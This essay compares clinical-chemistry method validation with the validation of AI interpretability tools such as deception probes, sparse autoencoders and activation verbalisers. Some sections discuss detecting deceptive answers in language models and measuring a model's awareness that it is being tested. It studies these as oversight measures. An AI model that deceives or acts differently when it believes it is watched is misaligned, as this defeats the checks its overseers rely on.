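# Limits of the clinical-chemistry analogy for validating interpretability tools

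## Laboratory tests, interpretability tools and the comparison between them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model rather than its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Researchers build tools that translate some of those numbers into something a person can use, such as a score for deception or a paragraph of English. Developers have begun to rely on such tools in safety work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic used to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

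Hospitals have long needed to know how far to trust blood tests. Clinical chemistry, the discipline that measures substances in blood and other body fluids, addresses this through method validation. This means gathering evidence that a method is good enough for its intended use before anyone depends on the results. Some researchers want developers to validate interpretability tools in a similar way. Whether developers can do so depends on how alike the two kinds of measurement are.

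### A glucose test from sample to result

When a doctor orders a fasting glucose test for suspected diabetes, the procedure starts well before the sample reaches a machine. In *Guidelines and Recommendations for Laboratory Analysis*, Sacks, Arnold and colleagues (2023) recommend that the patient fast for at least eight hours and give blood in the morning, because fasting glucose is lower in the afternoon and a test then would miss many cases.

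Glucose is the analyte, the substance the test measures, but its measured concentration depends on the type of blood sample. Plasma, the liquid left after a centrifuge removes the blood cells, has a glucose concentration about 11% higher than whole blood from the same person. After a sugary test drink, blood from a fingertip gives results 20 to 25% higher than blood from a vein. So the laboratory has to specify a measurand, which the international vocabulary of measurement defines as the "quantity intended to be measured" (JCGM, *2.3 measurand*). Using "analyte" for this is an error, according to the same entry, because a substance is not a quantity. For diagnosing diabetes, the measurand is roughly the concentration of glucose in a fasting patient's venous plasma when the blood is drawn.

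The definition should include the moment because blood cells keep consuming glucose in the tube, at an average of 5 to 7% an hour. *Comparison of glucose concentrations in simultaneously collected plasma and serum samples* ranks this loss as the most significant error that arises before analysis. Sodium fluoride, a common additive, barely slows the loss in the first hour. Sacks and colleagues cite a study in which samples in tubes that also contained a citrate buffer lost only 0.3% in two hours. If a sample in the wrong tube reaches the laboratory late, even a flawless analyser would measure the glucose left in the tube rather than the concentration when the blood was drawn.

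The analyser measures glucose indirectly. In the common hexokinase method, which *The Evolution of Next-Generation Glucose Monitoring Systems* describes, one enzyme attaches a phosphate group to each glucose molecule and a second enzyme oxidises the product. The second reaction produces NADH, which absorbs light at a wavelength of 340 nanometres, in fixed proportion to the glucose. The analyser measures how much a beam of this light dims, and the laboratory uses calibrators, which are samples of known concentration, to convert the dimming into a glucose concentration.

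Those known values come from reference materials, which are samples with a documented value. Dahya, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an isotope dilution gas chromatography − mass spectrometry*, describe a method at the top of this chain. Working at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), they built a glucose method accurate enough to check routine methods against. They made six calibrators, from 0.75 to 21 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), by weighing out glucose of 99.7% purity from the US national standards institute, NIST. They added a known amount of glucose containing heavy carbon atoms to every sample and calculated the concentration from the ratio of ordinary to heavy glucose.

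Blood also contains proteins, salts and other sugars. Everything in a sample other than the analyte is its matrix, and the matrix can disturb the reading. Dahya and colleagues checked for this by measuring the calibration line in water, in synthetic serum and in pooled human serum (serum is the liquid part of clotted blood). The slopes were 273.31, 271.96 and 271.05, within 1% of each other. They also tested seven other sugars, and none interfered perceptibly.

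Bias is a method's systematic error, the average amount by which its results are too high or too low. The CDC method's results were within 0.79% of the documented value on each of eight serum reference materials. Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same sample agree. Chemists usually express it as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The CDC method's was at most 1.11%. A method can be precise and still have a large bias. Dahya and colleagues tested two point-of-care analysers of a kind common in healthcare settings. One varied by at most about 3% on any sample, but its results were 9.45% too high on average and 16% too high for samples with dangerously low glucose. Bias also occurs in central laboratories. Sacks and colleagues cite a comparison of about 6,000 clinical laboratories in which 40.6% of peer groups (laboratories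 sharing a method) showed significant bias against a reference procedure, in some cases as much as 13%.

Laboratories validate a method mostly before putting it into service. During routine use, they repeatedly measure known samples to detect drift, a practice called quality control. *System accuracy evaluation of 18 CE-marked current-generation blood glucose monitoring systems*, for instance, reports daily measurements of a NIST reference material on the study's two comparison analysers. Biases stayed within 2.2% on one analyser and 1.7% on the other.

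A laboratory that checks only itself can miss its own mistakes, so outside bodies run external quality assessment. They send blind samples to many laboratories and compare the results. The hospital laboratory in *Diagnosis of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus with Point-of-Care Methods for Glucose* takes part in such a scheme and has also found, from 50 measurements, that its coefficient of variation is about 1%. Sacks and colleagues want these schemes to use commutable samples, which behave in the measuring method as real patient samples do, and they suggest fresh frozen plasma.

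Finally, the doctor compares the result with the diagnostic threshold of 7.0 mmol/L. Sacks and colleagues calculate that a patient whose true value is 7.0 will get a result between 6.1 and 7.9 in 95% of cases. Most of that spread comes from day-to-day variation in the patient's glucose; the assay alone would give a range of 6.6 to 7.4. The doctor can allow for this uncertainty because it has been measured, and it is one reason a single high result normally needs confirmation.

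### What interpretability tools take in and give out

Most interpretability tools start from an activation, the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one position in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected single artificial neurons by hand. More systematic methods followed, and by mid-2024 some worked on models with billions of parameters.

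A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one labelled property from a model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes for deception on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used about 200 short factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They fed in each statement as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement was the same both times, only the instruction could make the activations differ. They also dropped the last five tokens (word fragments) of each statement to stop the probe from simply learning which statements were true.

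The probe takes an activation, in this case averaged over the response, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Natarajan and colleagues tried the standard version on ten other collections of honest and deceptive answers. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.689. On one collection, in which models were under pressure to contradict facts they had learned, the AUC was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

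**Sparse autoencoders.** Unlike a probe, which can find only what its maker has labelled in advance, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its output for one activation is a short list of features with their strengths. The features come without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a person or another model must look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and note what they have in common. If those inputs are glowing film reviews, the obvious name is "positive sentiment".

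The label given to a feature may be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every such label as a hypothesis, and uses sentiment to show that one label can cover several different claims. A feature might predict the sentiment of a text without the model using it for anything. Researchers might also be able to change the model's tone by adjusting the feature, but that would not prove that the model uses it to judge sentiment. Each of these claims needs a separate test.

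An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pair it with a second network, the reconstructor, which predicts the original activation from the description alone. They train the two networks together to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original. They measure recovery by the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

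This training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The team keeps them readable by first training both networks on text summaries and by adding a penalty during the main training. Some descriptions still contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions.

In the team's introductory example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description referred repeatedly to a rabbit, which suggests that the model had already selected the rhyme.

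Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested that suggestion by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting activations to the model's own activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the resulting verses were odd. Researchers often use steering to check the other tools because it produces a change in behaviour rather than a reading.

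### Interpretability tools as instruments

An early statement of the comparison is *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. It criticizes a popular proposal to have people examine parts of a network and write up what they see, then train a second network to produce similar write-ups. The post likens this to building a thermometer by having many people touch things and report how hot they felt, then training a network to imitate the reports. A real thermometer is better because it gives a simple output that everyone understands in the same way, and that output reliably predicts other events, such as which of two objects will cool down when they touch. The hope was for a similar interpretability tool that a researcher could point at part of a network to get a simple reading with predictive power across many contexts.

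More recent work also borrows the laboratory's vocabulary. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) treats common calculations on activations as instruments that can break, and warns that a broken one returns a plausible number and no error message. Reblitz-Richardson documents six such failures and ties each to a detectable warning sign, so that other researchers can check whether their own set-up is at risk. The main remedy is to calibrate each instrument on positive controls, cases in which the researcher knows that the target is present. (In negative controls, the target is known to be absent.) If an instrument does not respond to a positive control, its failure to respond elsewhere is not evidence that the target is absent.

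Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, expresses the comparison as an equation, y = Ax + w. Here x is the map of internal effects that the researcher wants, each row of A describes one intervention on the model, y holds the readings and w collects the errors. The paper recommends starting with measurements that need few resources, testing the result on held-out interventions, and correcting any simple mismatch by calibration, all of which would be familiar to a chemist. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability could be a way of evaluating models in its own right, alongside benchmarks, if it met scientific standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. The paper rates four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and finds that none meets all three standards.

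In an early objection, one reader of the Alignment Forum post argued that people can measure weight and temperature coherently because they understand the laws that govern them, and that nobody has comparable laws for alignment. The reply was that researchers have to discover which quantities are natural to measure and cannot choose them. Another commenter thought the interesting attributes were closer to psychological constructs than to physical properties, in which case human reports might be the best measure available. Anthropic's researchers raised a related worry in their Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. They argued that mature fields can rely on standard summary statistics because they have learned the pitfalls, but that a young field that does the same can easily misinterpret them.

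Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbaliser to measure evaluation awareness, a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. They acknowledged that no ground truth exists to check these measurements against. They could, however, check the direction of change. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often after the team rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic.

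### The argument against the comparison

Put together, objections of this sort make an argument with four premises.

1. **There is no stable analyte.** Glucose is the same molecule in every patient, and it was there before anyone built a test for it. Nothing guarantees that two models share a thing called "deception", or that one model contains it as a single thing. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) draws the contrast with a thermometer, whose quantity has a definition independent of any particular instrument; a learned measuring function itself determines what its numbers stand for. *Position* (2026) points out that claims from sparse autoencoders assume that the model has a true set of features to recover. For deception there is also direct evidence of variety. The best single probe that Natarajan and colleagues could select raised the average AUC only from 0.689 to 0.721, while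 picking the best probe for each kind of deception, with hindsight, raised it to 0.797.

2. **The targets change.** Human blood stays much the same from one decade to the next. Developers retrain their models constantly and replace them with larger ones. A verbaliser learns the activations of one specific model, but an auditor will more likely receive a fine-tuned copy, that is, a version with some further training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit itself.

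3. **The evaluators adjust the tools.** A routine glucose analyser runs a set procedure. Interpretability researchers choose the layer, the training examples and the prompts, and often the same people then judge how well the tool works. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Similar trouble affects circuits, the sets of model components that researchers credit with carrying out a task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that findings about circuits flip at a rate of 0.73 under defensible changes of analysis. Standardising the most influential choice, the metric, removes only 0.14 of that.

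4. **Each tool sees too few uses.** Laboratories learn their error rates from daily controls and from surveys that cover thousands of sites. An interpretability tool may serve in a handful of audits before a newer one replaces it. Reblitz-Richardson's evidence comes from four models within a single research programme, each failure appears in only one or two of them, and replication by outsiders has yet to happen.

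Laboratory validation, on this argument, does not carry over to interpretability. There is no analyte, so there can be no reference material, and nobody can calculate a bias without one. Figures for last year's model do not apply to this year's, and if evaluators keep adjusting a tool, its figures do not describe a fixed method. The tools are also used too rarely for anyone to build up error rates. A developer could still run a probe on some known cases and publish the percentages. But according to the argument, nobody could use those percentages to judge how wrong the next reading is likely to be, as a doctor can with a glucose result.

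## Fit-for-purpose validation and what each part of it assumes

All four premises compare interpretability with something like a glucose test. Glucose is an unusually convenient analyte because a chemist can buy it almost pure, weigh it and dissolve it to a known concentration. Laboratories also measure many substances that nobody can supply in that form. They decide when such a test is good enough to use through fit-for-purpose validation, which requires less than the glucose example suggests.

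### Why performance figures need a purpose

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines method validation as objective evidence that the "particular requirements for a specific intended use are fulfilled". Cummings, Raynaud and colleagues (2010), in *Fit-for-purpose biomarker method validation for application in clinical trials of anticancer drugs*, quote this definition and argue that people often overlook its full implications. They write about biomarkers, measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect.

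In their account, validation has two parts. The laboratory establishes what the test is for and how much error is acceptable, and it measures how the test performs. The decisive step is to compare the measured performance with the acceptable error. A laboratory that compares its figures with limits unconnected to any purpose has not validated the method in ISO's sense, however good the figures look. It can still use the figures to confirm that the assay is working and to trace faults.

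A glucose test with a coefficient of variation of 12% would give results from about 5.4 to 8.6 mmol/L for a patient exactly at the diagnostic threshold of 7.0, so it would be useless for diagnosing diabetes. A protein assay with the same coefficient of variation would be adequate in a trial of a drug that cuts the protein's level by three quarters.

Somebody therefore has to state the purpose early. Eurachem's *The importance of being fit for purpose* (2025), a leaflet from a European network of analytical laboratories, describes how a laboratory translates a customer's problem into a required level of performance. According to Eurachem's *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies*, the plan should set a target value for each characteristic, and the way of judging the outcome, before any experimental work starts. *A European Bioanalysis Forum recommendation for requiring a context-of-use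 statement* (Cowan, Kunz and Blattmann, 2024) makes whoever requests the data responsible for stating the purpose.

Most published figures for interpretability tools come without such a statement. The recovery score that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for their verbaliser would help an engineer notice a failed training run, but an auditor cannot tell from it how often a description will be wrong about a model's intentions. The deception probe's modest average AUC might be good enough for choosing which of ten thousand transcripts a person should read first, but it would be nowhere near sufficient for declaring a model honest.

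### The five stages

Cummings and colleagues divide fit-for-purpose validation into five stages. The first, which they consider perhaps the most critical, is to define the purpose and choose a candidate assay. In the second, the laboratory assembles the reagents, writes the validation plan and classifies the assay, because its class determines the checks.

In the third stage, the laboratory runs experiments to measure the assay's performance, judges whether it is fit for its purpose and writes a standard operating procedure. In the fourth, it runs the assay on samples from a clinical study, which reveals problems with collection, storage and stability. The fifth stage is routine use, with quality control, blind samples from outside bodies and checks on each new batch of reagents.

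Most of the evidence on interpretability tools so far, including the probe tests by Natarajan and colleagues, belongs to the third stage. Anthropic's use of a verbaliser in a pre-release audit is closer to the fourth.

The stages also form a loop, since the laboratory can return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem at any point. The approach therefore allows methods to change. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), the international guideline for measuring drug concentrations, covers such changes under partial validation. After modifying a method, the laboratory repeats as much of the validation as the change warrants, from a single check of accuracy and precision to nearly the whole programme.

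### Classes of assay and their checks

Assays differ mainly in the calibration standard available for them. A **definitive quantitative** assay, such as a mass spectrometry method, has a fully characterised standard that represents the biomarker, so the laboratory can calculate absolute concentrations. A **relative quantitative** assay also has a calibration curve, but its standard does not fully represent the substance in patients. A **quasi-quantitative** assay has no calibration standard but still gives a continuous number that describes a characteristic of the sample. A **qualitative** assay sorts samples into categories. These may be ordered, such as a score for how strongly a tissue slice takes up a stain, or unordered, such as whether a gene product is present.

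The list of checks gets shorter as the standard gets weaker. In the consensus table that Cummings and colleagues reproduce, only definitive assays need a check of accuracy in the full sense. Definitive and relative assays need a bias check, and these two and quasi-quantitative assays need a precision check. Every class needs sensitivity and specificity checks.

The strictest limits come from drug testing, where the manufacturer can supply the pure analyte. Repeated measurements may vary by up to 15%, or 20% at the lowest concentration the method can reliably quantify. ICH applies the same percentages to the gap between the average result and the true value. For biomarkers, Cummings and colleagues' review gives default limits of 25% and 30%, which laboratories can adjust case by case.

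In routine drug analysis, a laboratory usually accepts or rejects a whole run of samples by the 4:6:15 rule. Each run includes six control samples of known concentration, and at least four of the six results must fall within 15% of the known values. The biomarker version, 4:6:X, lets the laboratory choose the percentage.

Critics object that the rule is too lenient. If a third of the controls can miss the limit in an accepted run, a third of the patients' results may miss it too, and Cummings and colleagues describe that as the best case. If each result independently has a two-thirds chance of falling within the limit, the run will pass about 68% of the time. Even a method that misses on half of all samples will pass about a third of its runs. ICH nevertheless kept a two-thirds rule in 2022, and also required at least half of the controls at each concentration to pass.

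Cummings and colleagues favour limits on total error, which combines bias and random variation. One technique for applying such a limit, the accuracy profile, estimates the range in which a stated share of future results, such as 95%, will fall. The laboratory then checks whether that range lies within the user's limit. This answers the doctor's question directly, but the recommended design requires 27 measurements (three samples, each measured three times on each of three days), not counting the calibrators.

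**Working with an imperfect standard.** Most biomarker assays that use antibodies to capture a protein are relative quantitative, because the available standard may differ from the protein in patients, which can fold, clump or bind to other molecules. Patients' blood already contains the protein, so laboratories have trouble finding a blank sample to add known amounts to. Cummings and colleagues conclude that a laboratory can evaluate precision and bias before the study, but not accuracy, and that even the precision and bias figures may poorly reflect how the assay behaves on patient samples.

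Two further checks help because they use real samples and do not require a true value. To test parallelism, the laboratory measures a patient's sample at several dilutions and multiplies each result by its dilution factor. If the assay works, the answers agree; one published limit is a coefficient of variation of 30%. For the second check, the laboratory measures some patients' samples again on a different day. ICH recommends repeating 10% of samples in studies of up to 1,000 samples. Two thirds of the repeats should agree with the original results to within 20%, or 30% for antibody-type assays.

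Cummings and colleagues illustrate the quasi-quantitative class with a commercial kit for nucleosomes, the packages of DNA and protein that serve here as a marker of cell death. The kit contains a positive control but no calibrator, so the result is the amount of light absorbed. The control is also of limited value because the laboratory has to prepare it in buffer, whereas patients' samples are serum or plasma.

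The laboratory concentrated on showing that the assay was useful in trials. It tested how well nucleosomes survive in serum and plasma, ran four to six replicates of the positive control, and remeasured up to six patients' samples as the main test of reproducibility. According to Cummings and colleagues, clinical studies then confirmed that the assay could register a drug's effect and predict response to chemotherapy. Some of them had worked on those studies, so the confirmation is not independent. But the example does show a laboratory validating a test for a purpose without ever knowing the true concentration in a sample.

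Quasi-quantitative and qualitative assays have fewer validation checks, and Cummings and colleagues point out the paradox that these assays perhaps most need to enter clinical use quickly, because only use can complete their validation. An interpretability tool used in only a handful of audits has little opportunity to complete its validation this way.

For qualitative (yes-or-no) assays, laboratories rely mainly on positive and negative controls. Good controls can be hard to obtain. Cummings and colleagues mention mice that lack a gene and cell lines engineered to overproduce the target protein. Interpretability researchers have something similar in planted-behaviour models, which they train to have a known hidden trait. In both fields, an engineered case may be easier to detect than a natural one.

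When no earlier validation data exist, the protocol that Cummings and colleagues cite recommends testing at least 50 positive and 50 negative specimens over 10 to 20 days. The laboratory reports sensitivity (the share of positives the test detects) and specificity (the share of negatives it correctly identifies). Eurachem's *Performance Assessment of Binary Output Examinations in Medical Laboratories* adds that both figures need confidence intervals, because their reliability depends on the number of known cases.

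### The FDA's guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on biomarker assays in January 2025. A newer version, dated 10 April 2026 in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, changes only the date and contact details.

FDA's *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers* (2026) recommends a fit-for-purpose approach. If the data will support a regulatory decision, such as whether a drug is safe and effective or what dose its label should give, the company should validate the assay fully, as ICH describes for drugs. If the data will inform only the company's own decisions, such as which candidate drug to pursue, the company may decide how much validation is appropriate.

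In either case, the questions are the same as for a drug assay: whether the method measures the intended analyte or something interferes, how much the results vary, over what range they are reliable, and how collection, handling and storage affect them. In its guidance, which is not legally binding, the FDA accepts that some of ICH's criteria may not suit a particular biomarker and encourages companies to justify any departures in their validation reports.

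The document, which is under three pages long, drew immediate criticism. IQVIA's *FDA Guidance for Industry on Bioanalytical Method Validation (BMV) for Biomarkers* (2025), a post on a laboratory company's blog, reports the European Bioanalysis Forum's objections that the guidance never mentions context of use and that it refers readers to an ICH guideline that explicitly excludes biomarkers. Both objections also apply to the 2026 version. The post argues that fixed limits are a mistake for biomarkers, because the precision a test needs depends on how large a change would affect the decision. Sometimes that means a stricter limit than the one for drugs. The post also reports that FDA representatives have complained for about a decade of substandard biomarker data in companies' submissions, so flexibility has evidently not always produced good evidence.

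The FDA's distinction would need care when applied to AI. When a drug company picks the wrong candidate because of a weak assay, it mostly wastes its own money, and the drug still has to pass a regulator before it reaches the market. An AI developer's decision to release a model is also internal, but it may be the last check before millions of people use the model. The evidence required should therefore scale with the consequences of an error, whoever makes the decision.

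### An approach for tests without perfect standards

The National Cancer Institute's *Sifting for gold dust in a mine of coal* traces "fit-for-purpose" to the nursing literature of 1978 and finds it first applied to biomarkers in 2006, after a 2003 workshop. Researchers adopted the term because the rules for measuring drug levels did not suit biomarker research. Many biomarkers, unlike drugs, cannot be obtained in pure form from a manufacturer and are already present in an untreated person's blood.

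Interpretability can differ from glucose testing in ways that fit-for-purpose validation already allows. Laboratories use quasi-quantitative assays with no calibrator, and nobody requires a bias estimate for these assays.

Gaps of this kind are still common. *Analysis types and quantification methods applied in UHPLC-MS metabolomics research* (2024) notes that drug assays have official validation guidelines, but no equivalent exists yet for targeted measurement of the small molecules the body makes. *SPE–UHPLC–MS/MS Method for Simultaneous Quantification of 50 Pesticide Biomarkers* (2026) describes a new urine test whose developers followed the principles of the FDA's guidance. They could not obtain a matching labelled standard for every target, so they substituted related compounds after checking recovery and interference, and reported the departure. One external quality scheme covers 18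 of the 50 biomarkers and another covers 11, so at least 21 are in neither.

Fit-for-purpose validation has also spread beyond blood and urine tests to medical scans. *The development process of 'fit-for-purpose' imaging biomarkers to characterize the tumor microenvironment* (Eertink, Bahce and colleagues, 2024) separates it into three parts. Technical validation tests whether different centres can obtain comparable readings, biological validation tests whether the readings reflect the underlying biology, and clinical validation tests whether the scan can safely and reliably detect the change of interest in patients. Readings can be fully comparable across centres without reflecting the underlying biology. Likewise, a deception probe could give the same scores in every laboratory and still be detecting something other than deception.

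The biomarker precedent, however, answers the complaint about missing reference materials better than the complaint about a missing analyte. Biologists knew that nucleosomes existed and could describe them before anyone made a kit to detect them, so they lacked only a calibrator. Researchers studying "deception" in a language model may lack both a calibrator and a clear idea of what they are looking for. The closer parallel to that second problem is a laboratory test whose analyte has no agreed definition.

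### Where the interpretability tools fit

A probe's score is continuous, but no calibrator links it to known amounts of what the probe measures. For example, nobody has a set of answers known to be 20%, 40% and 60% deceptive. The raw score is therefore quasi-quantitative.

A researcher might try to make calibrators by adding the probe's own direction to activations in measured doses, much as a chemist adds glucose to serum. This would produce a regular curve, but only because a probe necessarily responds to the direction it reads. The curve would not show how much deception each dose represents.

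Developers often want a yes or no, so they pick a cutoff and flag every answer that scores above it. Westgard and Westgard (2021), in *Validation of Performance of Qualitative Tests*, put such tests in a separate class, qualitative tests with an internal continuous response. Because the underlying number is available, the laboratory can use some of the checks for quantitative tests and can move the cutoff to suit the purpose. In their COVID-19 example, a test for infection needs a low cutoff, because an infected person with a negative result may spread the virus. A higher cutoff made sense for an antibody test, because people took a positive result to imply immunity, so a false positive was the dangerous error. Likewise, a probe that sends transcripts to a few busy reviewers should have a different cutoff from one whose negative results help to clear a model for release.

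Westgard and Westgard also recommend studying the zone around the cutoff, where the same sample may test positive one day and negative the next. The laboratory measures samples at and near the cutoff 20 to 40 times each. Westgard and Westgard complain that the positive controls manufacturers supply are sometimes far too positive to be informative about this zone. The same criticism applies to probe research that relies on models explicitly instructed to deceive.

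Repeat testing has to be adapted for probes, though, because a probe returns an identical score for an identical activation, and running it 40 times would suggest perfect precision. The variation that matters appears when researchers reword the text or retrain the probe. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* uses the term "measurement stability" for agreement between the versions of a measuring model that equally acceptable training runs could produce. This requirement is separate from predicting well, and standard evaluations do not test it. For a probe, measurement stability is the closest equivalent to a laboratory's day-to-day precision.

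Sparse autoencoders produce two kinds of output: the strength of a feature, which is a quantity, and its label, which is a nominal property. Measurement science has long distinguished the two. Barwick (2023), in *Terminology in Analytical Measurement*, explains that a quantity has a magnitude and is measured, whereas a nominal property, such as the colour of a spot test, can only be described in words and is examined rather than measured.

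Barwick also notes that the reference for a value may be a unit, a reference material or a measurement procedure. The only reference for a feature's strength is a measurement procedure, one particular dictionary applied at one particular layer, so the strength is quasi-quantitative. The feature's label needs its own qualitative validation, using texts in which the concept is known to be present or absent, because even a perfectly repeatable strength is no evidence that the label is right.

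The "omics" technologies, which measure large numbers of molecules at once, are a better parallel for using a sparse autoencoder to search for unexpected features. Cummings and colleagues say that these technologies often yield a set of candidate biomarkers, which a more robust conventional method then has to verify. A feature found in an audit could likewise be treated as a lead to follow up with a probe or a steering experiment.

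Verbalisers produce a paragraph of English, which is the hardest output to classify. It is nominal, with no fixed list of possible results. The current standard for qualitative tests, *Evaluation of Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Performance* (Budd and De Vore, 2023), covers only tests with two possible outcomes. Free descriptions are therefore further from ordinary laboratory practice than a probe's score.

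An auditor can bring them closer by fixing a question in advance, such as whether the description mentions being tested. The output is then yes or no, so the auditor can run a trial with 50 positive and 50 negative cases, provided somebody can establish which are which. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already did part of this when they counted mentions of testing. The person or model that answers the question becomes part of the method, so the validation has to include it. The validation also covers only that question, so good results on mentions of testing would not show that a description of the model's goals is reliable.

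None of the three tools is definitive or relative quantitative. They have no true value against which to measure bias, which seemed disqualifying in the comparison with a glucose analyser, but this rules out only checks that assays in their classes do not require. Those assays require good positive and negative cases, evidence of repeatability and experience in use.

### Which part needs which assumption

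Each part of validation rests on its own assumptions, of which four are the main ones. The first is that there is a reference value, meaning a known answer for some sample, which for a qualitative test may be only "present" or "absent". The second is that the target is stable, meaning that the thing measured in new samples is the same as in the validation samples. The third is that the method is frozen, meaning that nobody changes the procedure between validation and use. The fourth is that there are enough repeat measurements to estimate how often, or by how much, the method errs.

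A laboratory can partly create the third of these for itself. ICH asks for a detailed written description of the method and the validation procedure before validation begins. Interpretability researchers can do the same. The circuit study in *Explanation Multiplicity* followed a plan fixed in a timestamped public record before the confirmatory experiments. The paper also argues that researchers can measure the weight of interpretability evidence, and that this takes little work compared with finding the circuit.

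The table lists the main parts of validation and the assumptions each one needs. When an assumption holds in laboratory testing but not in interpretability, only the parts that need it fail. For example, a laboratory without a reference value cannot estimate bias, but it can still measure the same samples twice and compare the results.

| Part of validation | What the laboratory does | Assumption it rests on |
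|---|---|---|
| Intended use | States what decision the result will inform and how much error is acceptable | None of these |
| Written procedure | Records every step and setting before the tests begin | None of these; this is how a method becomes frozen |
| Calibration | Converts the raw signal into an amount, using samples of known value | Reference value, frozen method |
| Accuracy and bias | Compares results with known values | Reference value, frozen method, repeats |
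| Precision | Measures the same sample again under varied conditions | Frozen method, repeats |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Tests known positive and negative cases | Reference value (present or absent only), frozen method, many cases |
| Interference | Adds or removes something irrelevant and checks that the result stays the same | Frozen method |
| Parallelism | Dilutes a real sample and checks that the result falls in proportion | Frozen method |
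| Repeat analysis of real samples | Measures a share of the study's own samples a second time | Frozen method |
| Applying the figures to new samples | Assumes that the error found in validation also holds in use | Stable target, frozen method |
| Partial validation | Repeats the relevant checks after a change to the method | Stable target, plus whatever the repeated checks need |
| Quality control | Measures known samples throughout routine use to detect drift | Reference value (or an agreed value for the control), frozen method, many repeats |
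| External quality assessment | Measures blind samples that other laboratories also receive | Reference value (or the laboratories' consensus), stable target, many repeats across laboratories |

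## Whether different models contain the same thing to measure

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from sparse autoencoders whose results disagree, and people often confuse three kinds of disagreement. Two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features. Dictionaries trained on two layers of a model, or on two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), can also differ. And two separately trained models can represent the same text differently. Only comparisons between separately trained models bear directly on the premise. In the first case, the model is the same both times, so the difference must come from the tool.

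### Two dictionaries for one model

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed matters by training sparse autoencoders on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changing only the seed.

The entries have no fixed order, so entry 12 in one dictionary may correspond to entry 9,000 in the other. Each entry has an encoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to compute how active the feature is, and a decoder direction, which it adds when rebuilding the activation. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then pairs the entries one-to-one across the two dictionaries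 so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two features that pass this threshold have almost certainly not done so by chance, because random directions in a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the average cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions, ignoring the sign, as about 0.035.

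On Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30%. Training more dictionaries on Pythia reduced the mismatch only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary still had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Auditors who each train a single dictionary will therefore miss different interpretable features.

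The percentages depend heavily on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the active features, agreed better across seeds than the newer TopK design, which allows a fixed number of features to be active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a list of the features a model really uses.

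Two dictionaries can contain the same information even if their vectors don't match. Suppose each activation consisted of three numbers. One dictionary uses the three coordinate axes, and the other uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. All six vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any pair is their dot product.

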